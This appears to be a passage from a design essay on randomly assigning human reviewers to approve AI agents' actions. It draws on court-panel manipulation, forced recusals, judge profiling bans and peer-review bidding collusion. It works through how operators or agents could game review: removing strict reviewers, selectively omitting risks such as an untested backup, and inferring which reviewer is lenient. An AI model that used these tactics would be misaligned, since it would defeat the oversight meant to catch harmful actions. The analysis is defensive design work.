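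But it could not act on the breach, because a law of December 2019 barred courts from treating a panel as unlawful because the assignment rules had been broken. The company's side argued that those rules were merely administrative and existed to share out work. The Court of Justice disagreed and held that EU law does not allow a blanket ban on reviewing reassignments, because officials could then break the rules without consequence. It added that judges need protection from undue influence inside their own court as well as from politicians.

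An operator could use a published standby list in the same way. If the lenient reviewer from the ten-reviewer example is on standby on Thursday, the operator only has to make sure that the reviewer the software draws is unavailable that day. The harmful action's chance of approval then rises from 10.5% to 60%. Drawing the substitute at random removes most of that advantage, and making the action wait for a reviewer who will be back on Friday removes the rest.

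### Choosing two judges out of three

In September 2025 Poland's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, changed the courts' operating rules by ordinance. The new rules let court officials choose two members of a three-judge panel, and the third is drawn at random.

wPolityce's *Rzecznik TSUE uznał losowy przydział spraw sędziom za poprawny*, from a news site hostile to Żurek, describes the ordinance as the end of random assignment. It notes that he began replacing court presidents across the country before he issued it, which matters because presidents influence who holds the other posts in a court. *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025), a polemic against the government, links the change to manipulation of panels in criminal cases. President Karol Nawrocki called it an "ostentatious act of lawlessness". wPolityce also reports that the Constitutional Tribunal found the ordinance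 contrary to statute and to the constitution.

Choosing some panel members can make scheduling easier. Three judges drawn separately need a free date in common, and an official who knows their calendars can find colleagues who already sit together. wPolityce also overstates the change, because the draw still picks one judge. Spielmann concluded that EU law permits a random draw, not that it requires one, so wPolityce's argument that his approval of SLPS demolishes Żurek's case is weak.

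Two judges on a panel of three can outvote the third. Suppose a pool of ten reviewers has two lenient ones, who each approve a harmful action with probability 0.6, and eight strict ones, who each approve it with probability 0.05. Three reviewers vote independently.

| How the organisation forms the panel | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Draws all three | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| An official picks both lenient reviewers and the software draws the third | 38.4% | 1.8% |

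When two votes are enough, drawing the third reviewer provides no protection against this official. The pool has no other lenient reviewer, so the official could do no better by choosing all three. When all three must approve, the drawn reviewer has a veto, which cuts the harmful action's chance of approval from 38.4% to 1.8%. Requiring unanimity also blocks more harmless actions. If each reviewer approves a harmless action 95% of the time, the share that passes falls from 99% to 86%.

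An organisation can therefore choose some reviewers for their expertise fairly safely, as long as it draws at least one reviewer at random and the others cannot outvote that person.

### How often people changed panels in Switzerland

Polish courts have argued over individual replacements. Büchel, Kiener and colleagues (2022), in *Automated assignment of judges to court panels*, measured how common replacements were at the Swiss Federal Administrative Court, which has about 70 judges and hears appeals against federal authorities. They compared the logs of the court's assignment software, in use since 2007, with the judges named on the front pages of 47,291 judgments from 2008 to 2018.

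In 45% of the judgments, at least one panel member had been chosen by hand, and 39% of the panels had been changed after the initial assignment. These two groups overlap. Over the eleven years, 119 people had access to the software, including judges, clerks and administrative staff.

The members of 17% of the panels, which issued about 8,000 judgments, were later changed directly in the court's case management system, and the assignment software recorded neither the change nor a reason for it. This also distorted later assignments. The software gave new cases to judges with low running workload totals, but a judge who lost a case this way kept the credit for it, and the replacement got none.

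The assignments were almost never random, although some of the court's internal regulations described them that way. The software first selected judges with the right language and, in some divisions, the right specialism, then picked the three with the lowest combined workload. It used chance only to break ties, which hardly ever occurred. Anyone who could see the workload accounts could usually have predicted the next panel, as an operator can by counting cards.

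Büchel and colleagues caution against treating manual changes as manipulation. Some are unavoidable in any working court, and they did not examine whether the changes affected rulings. Most of the recorded reasons for later changes were problems that simple adjustments to the software could have solved. For example, starting in 2013 the court could give difficult cases extra weight in the workload accounts, but only one division used the option, and 97% of judgments counted as ordinary cases.

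The 45% figure probably overstates how often an organisation would need to replace a single reviewer, because a panel of three has three members who could be replaced. If every panel had three members and people intervened in each position independently, a rate of about 18% per position would produce the 45% figure, which is still nearly one assignment in five. If an organisation plans for overrides to be rare, its staff may work around the software, as staff did in Switzerland.

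### What one removal is worth to an operator

An operator who dislikes the assigned reviewer may be able to give the request to someone else, mark the reviewer as absent, or move the reviewer to another team. Each of these can lead to a fair redraw among the remaining reviewers.

Suppose the operator in the ten-reviewer example can see who has been drawn and knows which reviewer is lenient. The operator removes a strict reviewer, lets the software draw again from the others, and stops on reaching the lenient one. With *r* removals available, the harmful action's chance of approval is

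0.05 + 0.55 × (*r* + 1)/10.

| Removals available | Chance that the lenient reviewer decides | Harmful action's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 30% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 32.5% |
| 9 | 100% | 60% |

Removing one reviewer after the draw raises the chance to 16%, as much as excusing five strict reviewers before the draw. An operator who waits can remove only the reviewer who was drawn, instead of excluding people who might never have been. If the operator can also name the replacement, a single removal raises the chance to 60%.

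Swiss case law seems to restrict later changes in a similar way. Büchel and colleagues explain that a court needs sufficient objective reasons, on record, to change an existing panel, and that those reasons must not have existed when the court first formed the panel. An organisation can adopt the same test. If a reviewer booked leave last month, the organisation should keep that reviewer out of today's draw or delay the action. It should not use the leave as a reason to remove the reviewer once the operator has seen the name.

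Hiding the reviewer's name until the decision also makes removals much less useful. An operator who excuses one strict reviewer without knowing whom the software has drawn raises the harmful action's chance of approval from 10.5% to only about 11%, compared with 16% for an operator who can see the name. The name can still leak if the reviewer asks the operator about the request or mentions it to a colleague.

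Mass reassignments need particular care. If a reviewer moves to another team, returning all 100 of their pending requests to the draw is easier to defend than returning only the three the operator cares about. But a harmful action may be among the 100, and few people will examine each one. Suddenly transferring 56 requests to one colleague would also leave that person less time for each, so the software should spread them out or let some wait.

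### Which reasons to accept

A closed list of grounds would stop an operator from inventing a reason to replace a reviewer. Büchel and colleagues recommend that courts state in their regulations which reasons can justify a later change. Polish law already had a short list, and the appeal court in the 2019 case could identify a breach only because it had a rule to compare the leave with.

For AI actions, the list could pair each reason with evidence and a fixed response.

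| Reason | Evidence | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Short absence | Calendar | Holds the action until the reviewer returns |
| Long illness or departure | Personnel records | Draws a substitute |
| Personal conflict of interest | The reviewer's statement, checked by someone independent | Draws a substitute |
| Overload | Length of the queue | Moves the newest requests, whatever they concern |
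| Lack of expertise | The type of action | Adds a specialist and keeps the first reviewer |

The fixed response to each reason for replacing a reviewer matters as much as the reasons themselves. If a claim of missing expertise only adds a second reviewer, the operator cannot use it to remove a strict first reviewer. If a busy reviewer always loses the newest requests, the operator cannot choose which ones are moved, but could still submit a harmful action just as the queue fills up to have it moved.

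Sometimes the drawn reviewer will be genuinely absent for longer than the action can wait. For example, a fault in a payment system may need fixing within ten minutes while the reviewer is on a plane. If the action is reversible, the software can draw a substitute immediately and have the first reviewer look at the decision later.

No list of reasons for replacing a reviewer will cover every case. A reviewer might discover halfway through a decision that the payment would go to a relative's company, or lose access to the system that stores the evidence. The list needs an "other" category, and somebody outside the operator's team should approve replacements made under it. If that category keeps growing, the organisation should add the common reasons to the list and automate them. A dishonest party can also create a genuine reason for removal, such as a conflict of interest, and checking only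 that the conflict exists won't reveal that the party created it.

### Who controls the roster

The operator should not be able to remove a reviewer, mark one absent or approve a reason for doing so. In a large organisation, the personnel department could supply leave dates automatically, and a security or audit team could decide disputed cases. Reviewers could report their own illnesses, and the software could record who entered each report. The Swiss court's list had 119 users, more than one and a half times its number of judges, which suggests that access spreads easily when nobody has to justify it.

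Separation has limits, because the audit team may report to the same executive as the operator, and a company of twelve people may have nobody independent. Such a company could require two people to agree to each override, one of them the reviewer who would lose the request. It could also hire an outside firm to run the roster, which would cost money and make answers slower at night.

Spielmann, discussing the Polish minister, saw little difficulty in an executive body setting general rules for everyone, as long as outsiders could not interfere in a particular case. By the same reasoning, an operator might help decide how much notice reviewers must give before taking leave or how many reviewers a team needs, because the operator knows the work. Those rules should apply only to later requests, so that nobody can tailor a rule to an action already waiting for review.

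General rules can still favour the operator. A rule requiring a certain certificate may exclude most of the strict reviewers without naming them. Before adopting a rule, the organisation can check which current reviewers it would exclude.

### Recording and publishing overrides

Each log entry should give the original reviewer, the replacement, the reason, who ordered the change and who approved it. The software should write the entry at the time of the change and prevent later edits, given the Polish appeal court's suspicion about documents altered after the fact.

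The log is reliable only if nobody can make a change outside it. At the Swiss court, the case management system accepted a new panel without passing the change to the assignment software, so the two systems could list different judges. Refusing any approval that lacks a matching draw record guards against skipped draws, and it also works here if the record names the current reviewer.

Büchel and colleagues want courts to publish statistics on how they form panels in their annual reports. An organisation could publish each operator's override rate, but that rate alone would be a poor way to detect gaming. An operator with 1,000 requests a week might normally need a replacement reviewer for 4% of them, or 40. If the operator also replaced the first reviewer drawn for each of five harmful actions whenever that reviewer was strict, the total would rise to about 44, and nobody would notice the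 increase.

Counting high-risk actions separately works better. If the five are among 50 high-risk requests, the number of replacements in that group rises from two to about six. Six or more would occur by chance in only about one week in seventy. One such week justifies a closer look but not an accusation, though a second would be much harder to attribute to chance.

The organisation should also compare the approval rates of original reviewers and their replacements on similar actions. If replacements approve far more often, somebody may be choosing whom to remove. The comparison needs many overrides to reveal a moderate difference, and it can mislead if reviewers tend to be away when unusual requests arrive.

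Publishing the rates gives managers an incentive to keep them low, so they may leave requests with reviewers who are ill or overloaded. Staff may also look for ways to change a reviewer without logging it. Reporting the reasons alongside the rates would help, because ten removals for documented illness need less explanation than three marked "other". Staff would probably make fewer honest entries if the organisation treated every override as a failure.

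## Acting on the reviewer's identity: forced recusals and profiles of judges

Someone who knows the reviewer's identity may be able to get that person replaced without an official's help. In American courts, parties have forced judges to recuse themselves by hiring the judges' relatives as lawyers. A party can also keep the judge and study the judge's record to tailor its arguments, though France has made some research of this kind a crime.

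### Hiring the judge's brother-in-law

To *recuse* is to step aside from a case because of a conflict of interest. Since 1974 a federal statute has required judges to recuse if a close relative of theirs or their spouse's acts as a lawyer in the case. The parties cannot waive the rule. Congress wanted a clear standard because the old law left the decision to the judge's own opinion, but such a standard is also easy to trigger on purpose.

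*McCuin v. Texas Power & Light Co* (1983), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, describes two attempts to force a judge's recusal. Tilmon McCuin sued the power company for racial discrimination in 1975, in a division where William Wayne Justice was the only judge. More than six years later, and two months after Justice let the case proceed as a class action, the company added his wife's brother, J. Mike Rowan, to its legal team. Rowan had no reputation in this kind of case. The City of Tyler also hired Rowan, in 19 lawsuits over an undercover drug operation, after a random draw had assigned twelve of them to Justice.

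Justice passed the cases to another judge, Robert Parker, who removed Rowan and wrote that the practice was "fast becoming epidemic". The Fifth Circuit cancelled the transfer because Justice had to recuse himself as soon as he knew that Rowan had joined, and a disqualified judge who names a successor might choose someone with similar views.

The court sent the cases back for reassignment and gave the new judge a test. A party may not choose a lawyer "solely or primarily for the purpose of disqualifying the judge". If a party has done so, the lawyer must leave the case, and the new judge may decide whether the case returns to the original judge.

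The Fifth Circuit acknowledged that American law tolerates much manoeuvring by litigants. Plaintiffs can often choose among courts, and some states, including Arizona and California, let a party reject a judge without giving a reason. The court objected to hiring a judge's relative because a litigant could watch the judge's rulings for years, then veto the judge and make everyone start again.

### The nephew in Alabama

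The Northern District of Alabama had a similar problem with Terry Price, a nephew of its chief judge, U.W. Clemon. In 1996 the court adopted a standing order for parties who added or substituted a lawyer whose presence would disqualify the judge. The court would presume that they were trying to remove the judge unless they showed otherwise.

The Eleventh Circuit's *In re BellSouth Corporation* (2003) arose from a race discrimination suit against the telephone company BellSouth. The case was assigned to Judge Clemon, and Price joined the defence eleven days after the complaint was docketed. Another judge, C. Lynwood Smith, found that BellSouth had been sued 204 times in the district since 1991, in cases spread over 19 judges. BellSouth had hired Price in four of those cases, three of which had first been assigned to Clemon.

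If each judge had received an equal share of the cases, and BellSouth had hired Price without regard to the judge, the chance of at least three of the four cases starting with Clemon would have been about 1 in 1,800. Even if Clemon had received a tenth of the cases, the chance would have been about 1 in 270. Smith removed Price from the case.

The Eleventh Circuit left that order in place by two votes to one, although it found that Smith should not have applied the presumption. Price had represented BellSouth from the start instead of joining midway, so the party that wanted him removed had to prove its case. But Smith had also weighed factors that included the right to choose a lawyer, delay, expense and the potential for manipulation. The Eleventh Circuit approved of that method, and BellSouth and Price could not show the clear error they needed to overturn the order before the lawsuit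 ended.

The dissenting judge believed Congress had knowingly accepted some forced recusals in order to keep judges away from their relatives' cases. The majority worried that a rule that always removed Price could ruin an honest lawyer's practice, because he would remain Clemon's nephew for as long as both men worked.

The federal appeals court in New York had already adopted a simpler rule for its own panels in 2000. When someone hires a lawyer after the judges' names are known or knowable, and the lawyer's presence might force a recusal, "the lawyer will go and the judge will stay". The rule avoids an argument about motive, but it sometimes excludes a lawyer whom the client wanted for good reasons.

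### Conflicts that an operator creates

In AI review, the conflict of interest would usually come from the action under review. Suppose the software draws a strict reviewer for a $50,000 purchase, and the operator then switches to a supplier that employs the reviewer's sister. The conflict is real, so the reviewer should not decide, but the operator gains as much as it would by removing the reviewer in any other way after the draw.

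A submission freeze prevents this because the operator must choose the supplier before the draw, without knowing which reviewer to disqualify. If the operator asks to change suppliers after the draw, the organisation can follow the New York court's rule by rejecting the new supplier and keeping the reviewer.

That rule is easier to accept here than in court, because an agent can often buy from another supplier. If only one supplier will do, the software should draw a substitute reviewer. For the reason the Fifth Circuit gave, the reviewer who steps aside should not pick the substitute. The organisation can also count each operator's conflicts by reviewer, as Smith did, and ask the operator for an explanation if the conflicts keep disqualifying strict reviewers.

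It would be a mistake to let each side in an AI review reject one reviewer without giving a reason, as Arizona does with judges. Usually the only side is the operator, who would gain as much from such a rejection as from provoking a conflict of interest to force a recusal.

### France's ban on profiling judges

In March 2019 France passed a law that made court decisions freely available online and restricted what people could do with the judges' names. The amendment that introduced the restriction in the lower house of parliament forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Its penalties come from the penal code's provisions on personal data, which allow up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

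*France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the ban aims to limit forum shopping, which means choosing a court for its likely verdict. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, on the site pommedeterresautee, says an official inquiry feared that scores for individual judges would also encourage personalised campaigns against them. The piece is an insider's account, as its author testified about the issue and has links to a legal analytics tool.

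Despite the ban, published decisions normally keep the judges' names, according to AHJUCAF's *Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts* (2025). A lawyer can still read a judge's rulings one by one but may not turn them into a profile.

Critics object that the ban hides public information, because judges' names scattered over thousands of rulings reveal little until someone compares the rulings. Without a comparison, nobody can show that two judges in one court treat similar defendants differently. The ban may also favour large law firms, whose lawyers remember how a judge behaved in earlier cases and don't need a database.

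If an organisation that reviews AI actions banned all comparisons of its reviewers, it would lose its way of finding the lenient ones. It can instead let an audit team make the comparisons and withhold the results from operators and their agents.

### Why tailoring is riskier without an opponent

A lawyer who knows that a judge cares about the exact wording of a statute will start with the wording, which is ordinary advocacy. The opposing lawyer can study the same judge, correct a misleading account and supply whatever the first lawyer left out. When both sides tailor their arguments to the judge, those arguments may be more useful to the judge than generic ones.

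Suppose an AI agent wants to delete old customer records, and nobody has tested the backup for a year. One reviewer always asks about backups, while another cares mainly about storage costs. If the agent knows it has drawn the second reviewer, it can write a truthful request that describes the savings and omits the untested backup, and there is no opponent to mention it. Knowing the reviewer could also help, by prompting the agent to tell the first reviewer about the untested backup before being asked.

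### How AI systems adapt to the person they address

Research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users too readily, used to focus on training. The usual explanation was that models learned to flatter because people rated flattering answers highly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only weak support for this in three large sets of ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and much of that preference was for answers that agreed with people who were right.

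Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had found increases in agreement of 16% to 45% when three earlier models received a profile drawn from past conversations. It also found that models reflected users' views more strongly only when they could infer those views accurately.

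These experiments tested chatbots answering users, not agents seeking approval. Still, they suggest that an agent with notes on its reviewer might slant its request without planning to deceive.

It is less certain whether tailoring changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that personal information added less than one percentage point to a model's persuasive effect. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals personalised for the wrong person did worse than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises other research with similarly mixed results.

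Most of these studies gave the model demographic details, personality traits or values. A log of one reviewer's decisions on nearly identical requests could be much more revealing, so the small effects may understate the risk in AI review.

A model can also be very persuasive without knowing its audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems changed people's views on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for them. Relative to a neutral conversation, the AI systems also raised about three times as much in real donations as professional fundraisers did.

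The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

Much of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading offers little protection for AI review, because an approval only has to last until the agent acts. Reviewers may be harder to persuade, though, because someone judging a specific command has more to check than a member of the public discussing policy.

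### Limiting what the agent can write

A submission freeze prevents late conflicts and also limits tailoring. Suppose a request written for a particular reviewer raises that person's chance of approving a harmful action by ten percentage points. An agent that knows who has been drawn can raise the overall chance of approval from 10.5% to 20.5%. An agent that must write the request before the draw has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right reviewer, so it can raise the overall chance to only 11.5%. If the tailored request also lowers each of the other nine reviewers' chance of approving by one point, as the charity study's mismatched appeals might suggest, the gain almost disappears.

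The freeze protects only the first request. When a reviewer asks a question, the agent writes its answer for someone it has begun to know. The same-reviewer and related-action rules make this worse by giving one agent a series of exchanges with one person.

A fixed format reduces the room for persuasion in all of these exchanges. The software could fill in the command, the systems it affects, its cost and whether anyone can undo it, leaving the agent perhaps 50 words to explain the purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar limit by holding the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI systems then did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

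They did no worse either, and those debaters still shifted opinions by nearly ten points. The experiment also restricted length and speed together, so it does not show what a word limit alone would achieve. A short form can leave out an unusual danger, so reviewers need to be able to request more, preferably a particular document or test result instead of a longer explanation.

Every question and answer should go through the review software, where auditors and any later reviewer can read it. A ban on private exchanges would also cover the operator, who might otherwise tell the reviewer in person why the request matters. Reviewers would lose the option of a quick call, which could matter in an emergency, so the software might allow recorded calls for urgent requests.

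### An assigned critic

An organisation can supply the missing opponent by assigning a critic, either a person or a second AI system, to argue against approval. In the deletion example, the critic would look for a reason to keep the records and might discover that the backup had not been tested.

The critic needs access to the systems involved, because rereading the request would not reveal the omission. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. A critic who checks facts would therefore help a reviewer more than one who only writes a better speech.

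Suppose the critic finds the real problem in 70% of harmful actions, and that this cuts the lenient reviewer's chance of approving from 0.6 to 0.2 and each strict reviewer's from 0.05 to 0.02. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of approval when the critic succeeds is

(0.1 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.038.

When the critic fails, the chance remains 0.105. The overall chance is (0.7 × 0.038) + (0.3 × 0.105), or about 5.8%, a little over half the original chance.

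A critic that must object to every action will raise weak objections to harmless ones, and reviewers will learn to skip its objections. It should be allowed to report that it found nothing specific. Even then, a reviewer may take that report as a reason to stop looking, and a critic built on the same model as the agent may miss the same dangers.

The agent should get one short written reply, since the critic can be wrong. Longer debates would again favour whoever can produce the most text. Because a critic adds delay and cost to each request, most organisations would probably reserve it for actions that could do serious harm.

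### Recognising an anonymous reviewer

Hiding the reviewer's name makes it harder to remove, pressure or study that person, but the reviewer's habits can still identify them. One reviewer may always ask for a rollback plan, another may write in clipped sentences, and a third may answer only after 6 p.m. In a pool of ten colleagues, an operator could soon learn to recognise all three. A 2025 amendment in the Assemblée nationale cited the risk that automated analysis could likewise re-identify French judges.

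Decisions can give a reviewer away as well. In the ten-reviewer example, any unnamed reviewer has a 10% chance of being the lenient one. If that reviewer approves one harmful action, the probability rises to

0.06 / 0.105 = 57%.

If the same reviewer approves a second, it rises to 94%. An agent that knows one person is reviewing its requests could therefore discover that the reviewer is lenient without learning their name, and might have no reason to hide what it does next.

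The software can make reviewers harder to recognize by giving them standard reasons to choose from, releasing decisions at set times, and using a new reference number for each action instead of a permanent alias. Each measure has a drawback. For example, an honest agent can learn more from "test the backup first" than from "insufficient safeguards", and delayed decisions hold up harmless work. If an agent knows that the same reviewer is judging several actions, none of these measures hides a run of approvals. The audit team has to catch such runs, ideally by planting test actions that expose leniency before an agent finds it.

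### What anonymity costs

French judges and politicians have disagreed for years about how much anonymity judges should have. In *Amendement N° CL721* (2018), Forteza and Belhamiti noted that no European country concealed its judges' names and proposed keeping the names public but forbidding their reuse. The judges' union USM had warned since 2018 that the open database threatened judges' independence and safety, and it later asked parliament to remove names from published decisions (USM, 2025).

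An article in a 2026 criminal justice bill would have systematically hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks. In June, deputies in the Assemblée nationale adopted amendments to delete it. In *Amendement N°6*, Houlié (2026) argued that anonymous decisions would be harder to understand and analyse. Another proposal, from the left-wing party LFI, cited the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold every public official to account.

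The same objection applies to an anonymous reviewer who approves the deletion of a customer's records. The customer may want to know who approved it. An operator who suspects that one reviewer rejects everything from a rival department cannot name that reviewer in a complaint. Reviewers might also take less care if they expect nobody to connect them with the result.

An organisation can avoid much of this by hiding the reviewer's name from the agent and operator while recording it for auditors. A complaint could cite the reference number, and the audit team could compare that reviewer's other decisions before responding. This works only if the auditors are independent of the reviewer and the operator, because nobody else can check what the record contains.

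## Reviewers who collude with submitters: academic peer review

Hiding the reviewer's name from the operator does little good if the reviewer is willing to reveal it. A reviewer who has a private deal with the operator may also try to get assigned to the operator's actions instead of relying on chance. Large computer science conferences face this problem because they ask reviewers which papers they would like to review, and many reviewers have also submitted papers.

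### How conferences match papers to reviewers

According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026), the machine-learning conference NeurIPS received roughly 2,400 papers a decade ago and more than 21,000 in its latest cycle. Software therefore assigns the reviewers. For each reviewer and paper, it computes a *similarity score*, which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise and interests fit the paper. The score combines subject areas, the text of the reviewer's past publications and the reviewer's *bids*, which are answers such as "eager" or "not willing" for particular papers. The software then picks the assignment with the highest total score among those that give every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

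Bids strongly affect which papers reviewers receive. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Reviewers had bid positively on 77.4% of the papers they received, and the organisers estimated that about four in five of those matches might not have happened without the bids. A reviewer gives up nothing by bidding, and the software cannot distinguish a reviewer who is interested in a paper from one who wants to help its author.

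### The allegations

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites an article about fraud in computer architecture conferences. The article says that investigators in another field found committee members and authors who had "colluded to bid and push for each other's papers", but it doesn't name the people or the conference. Public accounts of such cases are usually this vague, so outsiders cannot tell how common collusion is.

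In August 2026, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had evidence suggesting people were coordinating bids outside the conference's system. It was still investigating and did not say anyone had broken the rules. It also noted that two authors can end up reviewing each other's papers innocently, for example in a narrow field.

Xing and Brian present three public posts in which people look for strangers to trade bids and high scores with. They translated and paraphrased the posts and removed all names, so readers can't check them. The posts also don't show that anyone completed a deal.

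Under their mathematical model, such deals should be fragile because a reviewer who has received a partner's paper gains nothing directly by praising it. The partner decides separately what to write in return. Inflating the score takes effort and risks a penalty, so a selfish reviewer would break the promise. Deals can survive if the same people meet again at the next deadline and remember who kept their word. Colleagues in one organisation meet every day, so an operator and a friendly reviewer can sustain a deal much more easily than two strangers can.

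### How well malicious bids work

Jecmen and colleagues ran their 2022 experiment in a graduate course on AI at Carnegie Mellon University. They gave 56 students profiles as reviewers for an imaginary conference with 28 papers. In the first phase, 35 students bid honestly. In the second, 31 bid to get assigned particular papers, mostly those by other members of their secret group of two to four. The instructions warned them that the organisers would look for suspicious bids.

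The researchers then simulated assignments, mixing each group with randomly chosen honest bidders. An attempt succeeded if the student received at least one target paper. The two most common strategies, which 20 of the 31 students used, succeeded every time. The simpler one was to bid positively on most of the target papers and a few others.

Three basic detection programs ranked the reviewers by how suspicious their bids looked. The best one subtracted each reviewer's positive bids from their negative bids. It placed the malicious bidders around the 25th percentile on average, so about seven of the other 27 reviewers looked more suspicious. The other two did no better than chance. One of these looked for pairs who had bid on each other's papers, but it worked very well in a simulated conference of 5,000 reviewers, where honest pairs seldom do so by accident. Groups of three or four could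 still evade it if each member bid on the next member's paper and the last bid on the first's.

The students had nothing at stake and the conference was tiny, but later work also found detection difficult. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud-detection programs on two realistic sets of bids. In one set, colluders could get assigned to review up to 30% of each other's papers without being detected.

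*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference with 140 language models as reviewers, both with and without collusion. Coordinated bids raised the share of target papers that reached the intended reviewer from about 20% to more than 60%. One detector caught 16 of the 18 colluders but flagged 89 reviewers in total. A stricter one flagged about four reviewers, three of them colluders, and missed the other 15 colluders. Colluders in this simulation chose papers in their own field, as honest reviewers also do.

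### Capping the chance of any match

In 2020, Jecmen and colleagues proposed limiting how often a malicious bid succeeds, since organisers can't reliably identify colluders. Their method has four steps.

1. The software calculates the similarity score *S* for each reviewer and paper as usual.

2. The organisers choose a cap *Q*, the highest probability with which a reviewer may receive a particular paper. They can set a lower cap for pairs they distrust, such as a reviewer and a former co-author.

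3. The software chooses a probability *F* for every pair. It looks for the values that

   maximise the sum of *S* × *F* over all pairs,

   subject to three conditions:

   - the probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviewers it needs;
   - the probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than that person's maximum number of papers;
   - every *F* lies between 0 and *Q*.

4. The software draws an actual assignment with those probabilities.

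The third step is a *linear programme*, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. A bid can raise *S*, but *F* cannot exceed *Q* however high *S* is.

In the fourth step, drawing a reviewer for each paper separately could overload someone. Suppose two reviewers can take one paper each, and each has a 50% chance of getting either of two papers. Separate draws would give both papers to one person half the time. The algorithm instead changes the probabilities together. It raises the first reviewer's chance of getting paper one, lowers their chance of getting paper two, and makes the opposite changes for the second reviewer.

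It continues until at least one probability reaches 0 or 1, then repeats the process with the pairs that are still undecided. It chooses the direction of each change at random, with the odds weighted so that every pair keeps its original probability on average. In this example, one toss of a fair coin assigns both papers.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The data covered 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. With a cap of 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. The calculation took about 41 seconds.

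They also simulated a malicious bidder. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never received it without bidding, but always received it after manipulating the bids. The cap lowered that chance to 50%. It also sometimes slightly raised the chance that someone from an unrelated field would receive the paper, because each paper had more possible reviewers.

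Similarity scores are an imperfect measure of review quality, so a 9.2% lower score does not mean that reviews are 9.2% worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues studied two events that used caps, a 2021 workshop with a 50% cap and AAAI's 2022 conference with a 52% cap. They measured quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence, and estimated that randomness lowered those ratings only slightly. These self-ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality.

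### One specialist and two generalists

Suppose one paper needs one reviewer. A specialist has a similarity score of 10 and two generalists have 6 each. (The numbers are invented.)

| Cap | Specialist's chance | Each generalist's chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 8 |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 7.6 |
| 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 7.3 |

A cap of 30% is impossible, because the three reviewers' probabilities could then add up to only 90%. The 50% cap lowers the score by a fifth here, about twice the loss at ICLR, because the specialist is much better than the other reviewers. The loss would be much smaller if several reviewers were nearly as good.

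This case also shows a weakness in the 2020 method. With a 50% cap, it could give one generalist a 50% chance and the other none, since the expected score is still 8. If the favoured generalist is the author's friend, the friend's chance is twice as high as it needs to be.

Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, fix this by giving each further increase in a pair's probability less credit than the one before. One version replaces *F* in the sum with *F* − *βF*², where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. With *β* = 0.5, two generalists at 25% each contribute

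6 × 2 × (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25²) = 2.625,

while one at 50% contributes only

6 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5²) = 2.25.

The software therefore favors the even split. On bids from a 2015 conference, the new method spread the probabilities more evenly without raising the highest one or reducing similarity. On the ICLR data, the more even spread raised the highest probability by two percentage points.

### What conferences do now

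According to Xu and colleagues, several AAAI conferences have used the 2020 method, and OpenReview, a website that manages peer review for many conferences, has built it in. Conferences still use bidding. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, scheduled it for 29 September to 6 October 2026.

For its 2027 conference, AAAI is targeting direct swaps, in which two authors review each other's papers. In the main rounds of assignment, its software will not create a swap if both authors bid on each other's papers, and it will avoid other swaps where it can. Organisers will check the reviews in any swaps that remain, including those created when they add emergency reviewers. In its call for papers, AAAI threatens penalties ranging from rejection without review to bans of several years.

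A ban on direct swaps doesn't stop three authors from reviewing one another's papers in a circle, or a reviewer with no paper at the conference from seeking some other favour in return. AI review is more like the second case, since an operator might repay a friendly reviewer with help at work or a good word to a manager. A cap on the probability of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper covers both cases.

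Neither measure prevents a deal that begins after reviewers are assigned. Authors who learn their reviewers' names can contact them, and in November 2025 a bug in OpenReview exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that the leak had a very minor effect on ACL Rolling Review's reviews because reviewers had already finished nearly all of them.

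### A friendly reviewer in the pool

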